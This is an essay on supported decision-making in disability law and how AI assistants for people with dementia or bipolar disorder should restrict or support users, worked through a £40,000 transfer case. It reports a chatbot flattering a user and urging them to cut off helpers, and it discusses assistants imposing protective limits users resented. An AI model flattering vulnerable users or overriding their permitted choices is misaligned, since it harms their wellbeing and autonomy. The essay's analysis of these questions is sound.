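In disability law, helping people make their own decisions is called supported decision-making. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Legal capacity is the power to make decisions that are recognised in law, such as signing a lease. Governments must give disabled people access to any support they need to use that power. A woman with a learning disability might ask her sister to explain a lease in plain words and then sign it herself, whereas in substitute decision-making a guardian would sign it for her.

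Lawyers and governments disagree about whether the convention ever allows the guardian to sign. The UN committee that monitors the convention concluded in its General Comment No. 1 (2014) that it never does. The committee holds that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity. It says that if supporters cannot find out what a person wants, even after serious efforts, they should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their own idea of her best interests. In 2017 the committee urged the United Kingdom to abolish substitute decision-making, which the Mental Capacity Act permits.

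Canada and Australia had ratified the convention on the stated understanding that it allows substitute decisions with proper safeguards. Article 12 requires measures to be proportionate, to last for the shortest time possible and to be reviewed regularly and independently. Those who would permit substitute decisions argue that these conditions make most sense if someone may sometimes override a person's wishes. The committee instead applies them to support, because a domineering relative can take over a person's decisions while claiming only to help.

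The hardest cases for the committee involve people who express a clear wish while they are ill. Someone in a manic episode may demand to give away his house, even though he has wanted to keep it all his life and expects to want it again next month. His supporters are supposed to follow his will and preferences, but these conflict, and choosing between them comes close to substituting their decision for his. The committee's rule seems too absolute for his case, though it is much more persuasive for the many people whom nobody has yet tried to help.

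The convention binds governments, not companies, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. But companies that design assistants for people with dementia and similar conditions face the same choice. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment, which was mild in 22 cases, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. They interviewed 31 of them directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14. The systems they used, mostly for health and companionship, shaped or restricted what they could do in five ways:

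- limiting answers, for example by giving general health advice but no diagnosis;
- bringing in a relative or doctor before the user could act;
- asking questions and giving hints, so that the user worked through a problem;
- interrupting long chats and suggesting other activities or people;
- warning about risks and recording, often with a relative in charge of the settings.

Meng and colleagues class the questions and hints as enabling because they keep the user involved in the decision. They class the other four as protective because these reduce risk by limiting the system or sharing control with somebody else. When one man lost his medicine, an assistant asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered. Another man wanted to change the time of a reminder, but the app required a scan of a second person's face.

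People with mild impairment objected most to the protective measures. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," said a man whose assistant kept telling him to consult his family. Those with severe impairment rarely seemed to mind, but Meng and colleagues warn that some may have lost the ability to object. One caregiver said of a woman, "She just does whatever she's told." Others may have been content. A man with moderate impairment said the restrictions would once have made him angry but now suited him. Enabling features could also annoy people, especially when an assistant kept questioning someone who was tired.

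These are recollections from one set of interviews, without records of what the systems did. Still, they show how badly a single setting can fit people who share a diagnosis. Meng and colleagues would like systems to adjust their restrictions in response to signs such as slow replies or confusion. That would bring back automated guesses about capacity, and someone may reply slowly only because they stepped away. Their other proposal is better because it lets users say which decisions they want help with and find out why a system has involved somebody else.

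Meng and colleagues also cite 2025 research on older adults more generally. Ko, Nanayakkara and Huff found that they were curious about generative AI but worried about scams, misinformation and losing control. Ishibashi and colleagues reported that when AI generated options that matched people's preferences, this compensated for age-related decline in decision-making. If that also holds for financial decisions, an assistant that showed an older customer three suitable savings accounts would protect her better than one that refused to discuss them.

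### A request to move £40,000

Suppose Ruth, who is 46, has bipolar disorder and has told her assistant so. At one in the morning, she asks it to help move £40,000, nearly all her savings, into her current account so she can buy a half share in a boatyard. She may have planned this for a year and just be up late. Or she may be becoming manic, a state in which people often sleep little, feel brilliant and spend recklessly. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists the case of an adult with bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress whose delusions grew during heavy use of a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged the user to cut off people who were helping, and the user ended up in hospital with psychosis.

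The mildest measure is to make assistants flatter everybody less. Instead of calling Ruth's plan visionary, her assistant would tell her how much interest she would lose, ask what she would live on if the boatyard failed, and suggest seeing its accounts before paying. This would help any buyer, so nobody has to judge Ruth's state of mind. But she can ignore the advice, and companies have not yet eliminated flattery. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots on 677 conversation histories drawn from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that current models still behaved in ways linked to such spirals.

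A pause would burden Ruth slightly more. The assistant could suggest a break after several hours, since chatbots lack the natural stopping points of a book or a film. It could also wait a day before helping any customer move a very large sum. Both rules assume only that people in general choose worse when tired or rushed. A day's wait would help if Ruth were having one bad night, but a manic episode normally lasts at least a week. If she is well and the seller's offer expires at noon, she could lose the boatyard by waiting.

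Ruth could set a longer delay herself while she is well, for example by instructing the assistant never to help move more than £5,000 without waiting two weeks. This treats her as the expert on her own illness. In *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder* (2021), Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed comments from 565 British people with bipolar disorder about a related idea, a document asking doctors to treat them later even if they then refuse. About 82% supported it, mostly because they expected illness to distort their thinking. Their comments were about treatment, but the same reason applies to money.

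Ruth might try to cancel her limit at one in the morning. If the company lets her cancel immediately, the limit is useless, but if it asks whether she is well, it is judging her mind again. It could instead accept every cancellation, whatever the reason, but delay it by two weeks. British gamblers can already use GAMSTOP to bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they cannot reverse this early. A limit of this kind would not protect anyone who never set one, including people in their first episode, or stop Ruth from opening her bank's own app.

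Ruth could also name a contact. Suppose she asks the assistant to message her brother Tom whenever she wants to move more than £10,000. Tom might ring her, ask about the boatyard and notice that she is talking unusually fast, which the assistant cannot hear. This works only if she trusts Tom and he answers. Some people have nobody to name, and others would name a relative who is after their money. Ruth should therefore decide what Tom learns and be able to replace him. Tom supports her decision by talking to her, but he would be partly making it if the transfer needed his approval, so that arrangement should apply only if she explicitly chooses it.

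Human review is more intrusive because it begins with a suspicion about Ruth that she did not ask for. Software flags her conversation, and a trained employee reads it before the company does anything else. The employee might see that she has discussed the boatyard calmly for months and dismiss the flag. Such reviews would prevent many mistakes, but with the earlier example's 1% false-alarm rate, even a reviewer who dismissed nine in ten false alarms would leave more false alarms than real crises. A reviewer can also miss mania in somebody who writes well, and Ruth loses some privacy even if the flag is wrong. If the transcript leaves real doubt, the reviewer should ask her about the plan rather than guess.

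The last measure is to stop the assistant from making the transfer for a fixed period, such as 72 hours. It is the only measure that assumes Ruth probably cannot make the decision now. Her diagnosis, the late hour and the large sum are not enough to show that. The company would have a much better case if she had also written that she had not slept for four nights and that the boatyard would end all wars. Even then, she could make the transfer herself at the bank, and an episode could easily outlast the restriction. If she seems to be in danger, clinicians can assess her under existing emergency laws.

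The restriction should cover only this transfer, so that Ruth can still ask about boatyards, her medication or how to get some sleep. The company should tell her at once what it has blocked, why, and when the block will end. It should also let her appeal within hours to somebody who did not impose the block, and the company should have to justify it. The person hearing the appeal should ask her what she would live on if the boatyard failed, and how she has weighed that risk. If she can answer, the transfer should go ahead, even if that person thinks buying half a boatyard is a very bad idea.
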